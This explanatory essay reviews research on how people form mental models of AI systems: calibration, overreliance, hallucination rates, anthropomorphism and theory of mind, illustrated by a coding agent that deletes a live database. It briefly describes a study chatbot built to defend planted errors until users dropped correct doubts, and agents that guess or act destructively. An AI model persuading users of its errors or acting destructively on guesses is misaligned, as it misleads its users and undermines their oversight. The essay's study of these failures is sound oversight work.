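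Hoefer observed such comparisons when 18 people described their day to an AI calendar, some by voice. The system could usually handle a long, rambling account, but some people gave it short statements. Two of them explained that they were used to Siri or to Zoom's automatic transcripts. Computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less technical experience talked more freely. Some participants changed their style as they went on, and a few tested the system with deliberately odd commands, but most never explored its limits.

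Heavy users also disagree about what they are using. In interviews for *Beyond Tools* (2025), one person let a language model choose her courses and housing because she saw it as rational and more consistent than people. Two others saw these models as average decision-makers, and one of them used a model for social decisions because he considered himself below average at them. Users can easily test a model's consistency by asking for the same advice several times in new conversations. Assuming a model is average is risky because a system with uneven ability can be far above average on one question and far below it on the next.

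People also have different ideas about where their data goes. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) identified four mental models in 21 interviews about chatbots and the services connected to them, and notes that such beliefs guide privacy decisions. Sanchez and colleagues give an example from coding. Developers often list files that contain passwords in .gitignore, a file that specifies what Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, should leave out of the shared record. A developer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may unknowingly send those passwords to the company that runs the model.

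### Correcting the model or changing the system

Designers can try to correct such beliefs with a practice area where mistakes have no consequences. Hoefer suggests filling it with examples of the system's limits, because most users won't look for those limits unprompted. For a coding agent, the practice area might be a copy of a real project in which the agent reads a listed password file, or deletes a table that only looked like a duplicate. Developers could predict each step the agent will take and then immediately see whether they were right, which they seldom can at work. They would need to repeat the exercise after every major update.

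It is sometimes easier to change the system to match the user's mental model. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that users of a system for finding information held conflicting models of it and had more success when it adapted to their expectations. This is a poor solution when users expect incompatible things, or when matching their expectations would make the system less capable. But if many developers assume that an agent can't read files listed in .gitignore, the agent's maker could block access to them by default.

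## Judging when a language model is right

Users have to judge each answer from a language model, and they usually do so by how well the model did on earlier questions and how sure it sounds. Suppose the developer asks the agent whether the backup would survive a deletion. The agent has answered database questions correctly all morning, and it now answers "yes" in three fluent paragraphs. Neither its record nor its fluency is good evidence about this particular backup.

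### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use an answer they have seen to make a prediction about a different question. They call this the human generalisation function. In their survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could change their estimate. The survey did not name any model, and it produced 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects ranging from arithmetic to law.

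Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time. It predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would lower people's expectations of the model on a hard chemistry question, but a right answer would hardly affect them.

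These inferences would be sensible about a person, but they often fail for language models. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out where football players stood after swapping positions, then failed a problem worded almost identically. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second problem right.

A more capable model can therefore leave its user worse off. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. The second model does at least as well on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. With ten questions in each, the first model's user gets ten right answers and no wrong ones, while the second model's user gets 20 right and ten wrong. If a wrong answer does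 more harm than a right one does good, the first user is better off.

To test real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is BERT's estimate of how likely people think the model is to answer correctly, and α is the weight given to errors. The researchers averaged this over 500 pairs of questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. When errors and correct answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. When errors counted 99 times as much, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure before using an answer, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

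This reversal appears in their data but is very small. With errors weighted so heavily, the score almost exactly equals people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, and it hardly depends on how many the model gets wrong. People would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and those of Alpaca, a weak model, about 61%. The result therefore shows that people could foresee GPT-4's errors no better than Alpaca's, but not that GPT-4 did more harm overall.

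All eight models date from 2023. Researchers repeating the test with current models would also need a new survey, because people's expectations may have changed as they gained experience.

### How sure an answer sounds

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and researchers can use these probabilities to calculate its confidence in an answer. Users normally see only the text. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence in them. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

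Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both gaps. For the first they used expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

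For the second they used the area under the curve (AUC), which has a simple meaning here:

AUC = probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Each gap is the difference between the model's and people's results on the same measure.

A user can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model is right 60% of the time, a user who is 60% confident in every answer has a perfect ECE of 0. But that user cannot tell which answers are wrong, so their AUC is only 0.5. A developer overseeing an agent mostly needs a high AUC, because they have to choose which steps to check.

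In the first experiment, 122 people saw a model's answers with its usual explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Two models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a third gave short answers to trivia questions.

| Model | Questions | Model's AUC | People's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 350 multiple-choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 350 multiple-choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
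| GPT-4o mini | 336 short-answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at judging when the models were right, and they usually overestimated the models' accuracy. People who thought they knew a topic well were not reliably better at judging answers on it. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People would probably overestimate a more accurate model by less. The models' own confidence was also far from perfect. In about a quarter of pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it was higher for the wrong one.

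A second experiment with 179 people varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase).

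The model's wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest when the model wrote that it was "not sure", higher when it was "somewhat sure", and highest when it was "sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of always matching this wording to the model's internal confidence by analysing only the cases in which the two happened to match, and found that both gaps narrowed. Nobody in the experiment used an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence, so it is still unknown whether people would learn to rely on such wording or stop noticing it.

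Matching the wording improved people's judgement, but it did not make their own answers more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers. They knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning of uncertainty is therefore most useful when the user can act on it. For example, the developer who reads "I am not sure this backup would survive" can look up where the backup is stored.

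Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than they are, though their experiments tested neither. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after committing to an answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

### Judging one's own performance

People who work with a language model also have to judge their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they had to consult at least once per problem. Participants scored about 13 on average, 3 points more than people in an earlier study without AI, but overestimated their scores by 4 points. The same pattern appeared in a second study of 452 people,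 which included a group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment.

People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. Similarly, in the experiment described earlier, people who had learned how a writing assistant worked accepted more of its mistakes. In both cases, technical knowledge about AI did not help people notice when its output was wrong.

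Normally the people who do worst on such problems overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that this is because a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the quality of the work no longer shows how able the person is. A simpler possibility is that people who copy the same model's answers get similar scores, whatever their ability.

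According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem. They often copied in the question and accepted the answer, so they had little information about whether they had understood it. Fernandes suggests the AI could ask users to explain their reasoning. This could expose gaps in their understanding, as writing explanations did in the experiment on zips and flush toilets, but it would be tiresome for routine questions.

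Students can similarly misjudge what they have learned. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it and did not recognise the decline.

People also misjudge when they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use it for 20% of easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, but people given the choice used it for 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI for these tasks saved time or effort.

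### How people behave when they catch errors

Because people's confidence is a poor guide, researchers have looked for signs of overreliance in what people do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people three tasks and a chatbot based on GPT-4 that was designed to make plausible errors. People ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, and the researchers planted 11 errors in its summary and 20 in its travel advice. The chatbot defended its errors when people questioned them.

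For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in the final work. For the ranking, they compared how well people did with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. The researchers divided these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar ones, and looked for behaviour that went with high or low overreliance.

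| Behaviour | Lower overreliance | Higher overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting (summary, trip) | Read the task carefully first | No matching pattern |
| Copying (trip) | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone | Went back to it for each item |
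| Editing (summary) | Changed particular words and phrases | Scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks |
| Having doubts (ranking) | No matching pattern | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer |

The last row is the most worrying because these people had suspected a mistake. Their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?", and one person reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until it convinced them. The researchers had told the chatbot to stand by its errors, which probably made it more persuasive than usual. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which models wrongly abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. Whether a model defends or abandons an answer when challenged is therefore weak evidence of whether the answer is right. A developer who doubts an agent's report about a backup is safer checking the cloud account than asking the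 agent again.

The study shows which behaviours were associated with overreliance, but not that they caused it. People had 15 minutes for each task, so some may have copied text to save time, and copying is sensible when a model is nearly always right. Some patterns were based on very few people, such as the nine who had doubts. Most participants were young, and the researchers recruited all of them at two universities.

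Liu and colleagues propose using these signs to trigger help at the right moment. For example, when someone pastes a long passage, an interface could highlight the names and numbers to check. The researchers have not tested whether this would reduce overreliance. A false alarm would do little harm if it only highlighted text, but much more if it blocked the user's work.

### Experience with one model can mislead about another

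A user who has learned to judge one model well may judge another badly, because models differ greatly in what they do when they cannot answer a question. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses at, among those it does not answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

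Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis lists 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

To see what such differences mean for a user, suppose that one model guesses 59% of the time and another 5%, and that each answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. (The 5% and the 600 are invented.)

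| | Guesses 59% of the time | Guesses 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 20 |
| Questions declined | 164 | 380 |
| Chance that an answer is right | 72% | 97% |

Someone used to the second model could reasonably accept most of its answers unchecked. If they did the same with the first, more than a quarter of the answers they accepted would be wrong. Someone who switched from the first model to the second might waste time checking answers that were nearly all correct.

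A low guessing rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often, but it gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Users therefore need to know both how often a model guesses and how many questions it answers correctly. The test covers only factual questions, so it can't show how often an agent will guess which of two databases is live.

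Rates can change quickly, even within one product line. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, the rate fell from 60% to 54% (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The rate can also rise. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher overall than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, but guesses more often (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026).

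Different companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures, so a buyer cannot compare 59% with the rates OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post first gave a rate of 4.2% and later that day 2%.

### What the model itself can do

**Declining to answer.** A model that declines when it is likely to be wrong spares the user from having to judge the answer. Whether it should decline depends on what is at stake, as with the earlier rule for when a system should act. If a right answer gains the user G, a wrong one costs L, and declining is worth nothing either way, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than:

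L ÷ (G + L)

If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes 90 minutes, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. For a harmless question where a wrong answer wastes only as much time as a right one saves, the threshold is 50%. This rule works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

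Ordinary tests give developers little reason to train models to decline to answer. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, even a guess with a 10% chance of success raises the expected score. Artificial Analysis (2025) made this criticism of every major test, and its own test subtracts points for wrong answers. It also argues that attempts which might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing new code. For an agent, the value of such an attempt depends on whether a failure will be detected. A test may catch an error in the agent's code within seconds, but if the agent guesses wrongly which database is live, the first sign may be a customer complaint.

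**Expressing uncertainty.** Phrases such as "I am not sure" help only when a model uses them more often for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are mistakes. If it expresses doubt about 40 actions, including 15 of the mistakes, each of those 40 has a 38% chance of being wrong and is worth checking. If it expresses doubt about 800 actions, including 18 of the mistakes, the chance is only 2.3%, hardly more than the 2% for all actions. The developer would find three more mistakes in the second case, but would have to check 20 times as many actions.

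Too much hedging also does harm that these figures don't measure. Because low-confidence wording makes people less confident in an answer, a model that hedges everything could lead users to reject good answers. Other users might learn that the hedges mean nothing and ignore them when they matter, much as people miss rare targets after seeing many harmless items.

A shorter explanation removes some of the unearned confidence that length gives users. It will not make them much better at spotting errors, and if the model is usually right, it may make them doubt correct answers. The model should cut text that only makes an answer sound thorough and keep evidence that users can check, for the reasons given in the section on transparency.

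**Stating limits at the point of use.** Many chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice is the same for every answer, it cannot help users tell right answers from wrong ones. At best, it makes users more cautious about every answer. In signal detection terms, it can change their criterion for accepting an answer but not their sensitivity to whether the answer is right.

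A specific statement beside the answer, such as "I have not checked whether this state file is current", applies to only some answers and shows the developer what to check. Steyvers and colleagues' results support this indirectly, since people were better at judging answers when the expressed doubt varied with the model's confidence. But an agent that treats an outdated file as current will give no warning, so the interface should still show the file's date.

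A company can test whether its agent's warnings are informative by comparing how often actions go wrong when the agent gives a warning and when it doesn't. If the two rates are similar, the warnings are wasting the developers' attention. The company would need to repeat the comparison whenever it changes models, which could be several times a year at the current pace of releases.

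## Theory of mind: what users believe about an AI's mind

When an AI agent guesses wrong about which database is live, it often lacks a fact that the developer has. To foresee the mistake, the developer must keep track of what information the agent has as well as what is true. People do this with one another all the time, using theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and desires to others.

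Premack and Woodruff (1978) called this capacity a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because people use them to predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videos of a person struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on a problem that involved moving heavy concrete blocks. Sarah may have understood what the person wanted, but Premack and Woodruff acknowledged that she might instead have completed a familiar sequence or picked what she would have done herself. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

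Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard test of that understanding in 1983. In its best-known version, children hear a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The children then have to say where Maxi will look. According to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds answered correctly on both of two such stories, compared with 57% of 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of 6- to 9-year-olds. Forgetting explained few of the errors, because most of the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly remembered where the object had been at first. Other researchers later found that 4- and 5-year-olds often fail when Maxi's belief is true, so passing the false-belief task may not prove that a child understands beliefs.

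A developer can face much the same problem as these children. Suppose a colleague switches customers back to the old database at noon because of a fault, and announces it in the team's chat. The agent cannot read the chat, and its notes from the morning list the old database as unused. Everything a language model can use about the current job is in its context, the text it receives with each request, such as instructions, files and the output of commands. Its training gave it general knowledge of databases, but not of which one this company's customers are using today. Like Maxi, the agent will act on the old information, and a developer who has read the chat may forget that the agent has not.

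### Three ways to predict a machine

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked when it makes sense to predict a machine from what it "believes" and "wants". He described three strategies, or stances, that someone playing against a chess computer could adopt. Applied to the agent, they look like this:

| Stance | What the developer assumes | A prediction | What can make it wrong |
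|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The machine obeys the laws of nature | The run will stop when the laptop's battery dies | There are usually too many parts to work through |
| Design | Each part does its job | Terraform will delete everything the state file lists | A part breaks, or the developer has misunderstood the design |
| Intentional | The agent pursues its goal sensibly, given its information | It will delete the old database, which its notes list as unused | The developer is wrong about its goal or information, or it does not act sensibly |

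Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so the intentional stance was the only practical one. He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. An opponent makes the same prediction whether they talk about the computer's beliefs or its stored information.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* extends the argument to language models. It notes that researchers already use the vocabulary of beliefs and goals in their experiments, and argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining what these models do. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, object that people who apply theory of mind to an AI attribute mental states to it that it does not have. An overseer can leave open whether an agent has mental states, because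 they need to predict correctly what it will do, such as what it will delete.

The intentional stance works well when the agent has a clear goal, the developer knows what is in its context, and one action is clearly best. Grigorev's agent was trying to remove duplicates, and it treated a state file as the list of duplicates. Given that information, destroying everything in the file was sensible, and anyone who knew which file the agent was using could have predicted it.

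Developers' most likely mistake is to assume an agent has information it lacks. A colleague who heard at noon that the old database was back in use would still know it at five, but an agent that starts a new session may have no information from the previous one. Even within a long session, the software may shorten earlier text to make room, which can remove a detail the agent needs.

The stance also assumes that the system is well designed, and Dennett warned that its predictions fail wherever the design is weak. Language models have many such weak points because their abilities are so uneven, but people are slow to suspect them. Dennett observed that when someone behaves unexpectedly, others first suppose that the person had not heard something or wanted something else, and only later question the person's rationality. This habit can hide a fault in an agent. If the agent deletes a table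 that its context clearly marked as live, the developer may assume that it never received the warning and just repeat the warning next time. If the log shows that the warning was there, the developer needs a safeguard that does not depend on the agent using what it has read.

Another mistake is to attribute human motives to the agent. Dennett called his approach a "conceptually innocent" kind of anthropomorphism because it attributes only rationality, perception and action to a system, and leaves out human hopes and weaknesses. A developer who expects the agent to hesitate before a deletion because it would be afraid of losing customers' data goes beyond this stance. The agent may well hesitate, but the developer should base that expectation on its instructions and past behavior.

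Dennett saw no inconsistency in switching between stances. The developer can use the intentional stance to predict which command the agent will propose, then the design stance to work out what the command will do.

### Why people attribute minds to machines

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford ran an experiment in which a computer tutored people, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher than those who answered on paper or on another computer across the room, much as people rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks them. All the participants were experienced computer users, and they denied having been polite to a machine.

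In a later experiment, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one, and also found signs of retaliation. Nass and Byron Reeves had already drawn the sweeping conclusion, in *The Media Equation* (1996), that people respond to computers and television just as they do to other people.

These experiments measured behaviour, and the participants' denials suggest that they did not believe the computer had feelings. If a company asks its developers whether their agent has a mind, they could therefore firmly say no and still hesitate to reject its fifth request in a row.

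The effect may also depend on novelty. In 2023, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* argued that the "computers are social actors" (CASA) effect has disappeared for ordinary computers. The original participants used computers daily, but mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that behaved socially was new to them. If this explanation is right, social responses to chatbots may fade too. But chatbots have many more of the cues that Nass thought caused the effect, including rich language, attention to the user, some unpredictability and a role that people used to fill.

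Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why they do it more at some times. In *On seeing human* (2007), they proposed three factors:

- **Elicited agent knowledge** is what people know about humans, which they apply to something else when it comes to mind easily and seems to fit.
- **Effectance motivation** is the wish to understand and predict what something will do.
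- **Sociality motivation** is the desire for social contact.

*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reviews evidence from research on robots about two influences on anthropomorphism. A human shape, a voice and gestures remind people of what they know about humans. People are also more inclined to anthropomorphise something when they feel anxious about what it will do and think it is important to predict its behaviour.

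The second factor creates a problem for oversight. An agent with access to a live database is hard to predict and its mistakes are serious, so the developer has a strong motive to explain it in human terms. That motive may be strongest when a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

### Machines, tools or companions

Public descriptions of AI can also shape what people believe about it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with US adults who had little technical background.

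In November 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos had similar introductions, conclusions and graphics, but one presented language models as machines that predict the next word, another as tools with many uses, and the third as companions that show empathy. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities. A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups, which Chen and colleagues call cognitive, emotional and physiological.

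| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How humanlike language models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

All the differences except the physiological one were reliable. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities the companion video mentioned, so people had drawn conclusions beyond what they heard. Watching any video did not reliably raise attributions on average, but it made people more confident in their ratings.

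People who had seen the companion video trusted language models' outputs less (4.31) than those who had seen the tool video (4.77), with the other groups in between. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. So presenting an AI as warm and caring may make it seem more like a person without making its answers seem more reliable.

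Even after the companion video, people rated emotional capacities low. The second experiment used ten of the original capacities. The five "emotional" ones were having free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, and their ratings averaged about 2.2. The five cognitive ones, which included knowing and remembering things, averaged about 5.2. These people apparently thought that a language model knows and remembers things but hardly has beliefs or intentions. Chen and colleagues cite surveys in which people ascribe varying degrees of consciousness to AI. For a developer overseeing an agent, though, a mistaken belief about its memory is probably more dangerous than one about its consciousness.

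The videos match Dennett's stances only loosely. Chen and colleagues based the machine video on the physical stance, but its account of how a program picks the next word fits his design stance better. The companion video likened talking to a language model to talking to a close friend who truly cares, which attributes much more to the model than goals and information. The experiment therefore tested the effects of portraying an AI as a friend, and its results do not count against using the intentional stance to predict an agent's behavior.

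### Do these beliefs affect reliance?

In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional AI that Kim and colleagues had used. Theta was correct half the time, and its explanation contradicted itself in half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones.

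The companion video again raised attributions, but no video reliably changed how often people agreed with Theta. Average agreement was 76.6% after the companion video, 75.8% with no video, 75.1% after the machine video and 74.4% after the tool video (p = 0.49).

Contradictions greatly reduced agreement, from 85% of the consistent answers to 62% of the contradictory ones. The drop was larger for people who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%. In Kim and colleagues' study, the contradictions had arisen by accident in a few answers, so this deliberate test is stronger evidence for the finding.

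Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of AI as a machine keeps people vigilant. That is plausible, but their experiment could not show that this vigilance helps. Contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers, so rejecting contradictory answers meant rejecting as many right ones as wrong ones. Across all groups, people were right about 45% of the time whether or not the explanation contradicted itself. Vigilance would help only where contradictions are a sign of error, as they may well be in an agent's log.

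In an exploratory analysis, participants who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often. The researchers found no such link for emotional capacities. Each extra point on the cognitive scale was associated with about 1.18 times the odds of agreement (e^0.163), roughly the difference between agreeing 75% and 78% of the time.

In the first experiment, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If higher ratings cause more agreement at the rate the correlation suggests, that increase would raise agreement from 75% to roughly 76.5%. The experiment was too small to detect that change, so its null result rules out a large effect of the video on agreement but not a small one. The correlation may also have another cause. For example, people who find Theta's answers convincing may both agree more and rate language models as more intelligent,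 especially since some of them gave their ratings after the questions.

Some people seemed to rate Theta's cognitive capacities lower after experience with it. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average rating was 5.41 for people who had already answered the questions and 5.83 for those who had not. Ratings dropped similarly after the tool video but not overall, and the companion result, with a p-value of 0.042, needs repeating. Cognitive ratings also fell from 5.58 in the first experiment to 5.22 in the second. This may be because people had become more familiar with AI, but the two samples may also have differed from the start, since the first experiment screened people by how much they knew about AI and the second by how often they used chatbots.

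Both experiments measured the effect of a single video immediately after people watched it. The second experiment excluded anyone who used a chatbot more than twice a week, which rules out nearly every developer who works with an agent. The questions in that experiment had low stakes, and Theta's answers were fixed in advance, so nobody could misjudge what it remembered.

### Should an AI behave like a person?

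Designers disagree about how humanlike an AI's behavior should be, including whether it should call itself "I", express concern or make small talk. Critics argue that humanlike behavior misleads users about the system's limits. When an agent writes "I remember this table" or "I'm worried about this step", a developer may expect it to have a colleague's memory or caution.

Dennett came to hold a strong version of this view. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) discusses an essay for *The Atlantic* in which Dennett warned that creating counterfeit digital people could destroy civilisation. This warning is compatible with his earlier work, because a chess player who adopts the intentional stance knows that the opponent is a machine, whereas a counterfeit person hides that it is one. The warning therefore has little bearing on a coding agent that says "I" to a developer who knows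 it is a machine.

Designers who favour social cues argue that these cues let people use skills they already have. People don't need training to ask a follow-up question or correct a misunderstanding. In the running example, the agent needed somebody to tell it what had happened at noon. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* summarises studies of earlier chatbots in which social cues increased users' trust, enjoyment and satisfaction.

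Both sides expect social cues to increase trust and enjoyment, so measuring those cannot settle the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' results count somewhat against the simplest form of the objection, that people accept much more of what an AI says when they see it as more like a person. But the study did not test humanlike conduct, because it varied what people heard about AI in general and Theta wrote in the same style for everyone. It also did not measure whether people gave better instructions, the benefit the other side claims.

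It helps to separate the features a designer adds from the conclusions a user draws, as *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* does. A single agent can use some humanlike phrases that lead to correct expectations and others that do not:

| What the agent writes | Correct expectation | False expectation |
|---|---|---|
| "I deleted three tables" | The log will show three deletions | Probably none |
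| "I remember this table from last week" | Its context includes a note about the table | It recalls everything else from last week |
| "I'm worried about this step" | The step is risky | It will show concern before every risky step |

The first sentence has the same humanlike grammar as the others, so banning "I" would not address the problem. The second sentence would be safer as "my notes from 3 March mention this table", which keeps the conversation natural and shows the developer what information the agent is relying on.

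A direct test could adapt Wimmer and Perner's false-belief task. Researchers would give each developer one of two versions of an agent. Both versions would take the same actions and make the same mistakes, but only one would have a humanlike manner. During the job, developers would learn 20 facts, only ten of which would reach the agent's context. For each fact, they would predict whether the agent would take it into account. The researchers would also count how many of the missing facts developers passed on to the agent without prompting, and how many of its mistakes they caught.

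The humanlike version might lead developers to assume more often that the agent had facts it lacked, which is the harm the objectors predict, and also to pass on more of the missing facts, which is the benefit the other side predicts. If it did both, the number of mistakes caught would show which effect matters more for oversight. The test should run for several weeks, because both effects could shrink once the agent is no longer new.

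## AI systems that model what the user believes and wants

A developer may forget that an agent cannot read the team's chat, and an agent may leave out a fact because it assumes the developer knows it. Some researchers therefore build systems that estimate what the user knows, what they want and which of their beliefs are false. They often say such a system has a theory of mind, though in practice it needs only a set of estimates and a way to act on them.

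Suppose the agent is about to delete the old database. An hour ago the developer wrote, "if anything goes wrong, we'll restore last night's backup". The agent has since found that the backup job failed and that no other copy exists. The developer still seems to believe the backup succeeded, so the agent writes, "Last night's backup failed, so you couldn't restore this database if I deleted it." It leaves out the number of tables and the name of the new provider, which the developer already knows.

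A fact belongs in such a message if the user probably doesn't know it and it could change their decision. Leaving out a necessary fact is much worse than including an unnecessary one, because the company could lose its database, whereas an extra line takes only a few seconds to read. An agent can safely leave out minor details it thinks the developer already knows, but the interface should always show whether a backup exists before an irreversible deletion.

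### Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

Users rarely state their goals and beliefs so plainly, so a system has to infer them from what users do. The usual method is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to take those actions. The system multiplies the two for each possible goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

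Suppose the agent has to infer whether the developer means to retire the old database now or keep it for a month as a fallback. The developer renews the old server's security certificate and later switches off its alerts. The calculation uses invented probabilities and assumes the two actions are independent once the goal is known.

| Goal | Before | Chance of renewing the certificate | After the renewal | Chance of switching off alerts | After both |
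|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retire it now | 70% | 10% | 28% | 50% | 49% |
| Keep it as a fallback | 30% | 60% | 72% | 20% | 51% |

The renewal makes the fallback much more likely, but the second action brings the odds back to almost even. Because a live database is at stake, the rule for when to interrupt would then favour asking.

What people do also depends on what they believe. A developer who approves a deletion at once may think there is a backup, or may not need the data. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, therefore infer beliefs and desires together. In simplified form:

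P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

Suppose the agent starts 80% sure that the developer believes the backup exists and 90% sure that they would want the data back after a mistake. The developer then immediately approves the deletion.

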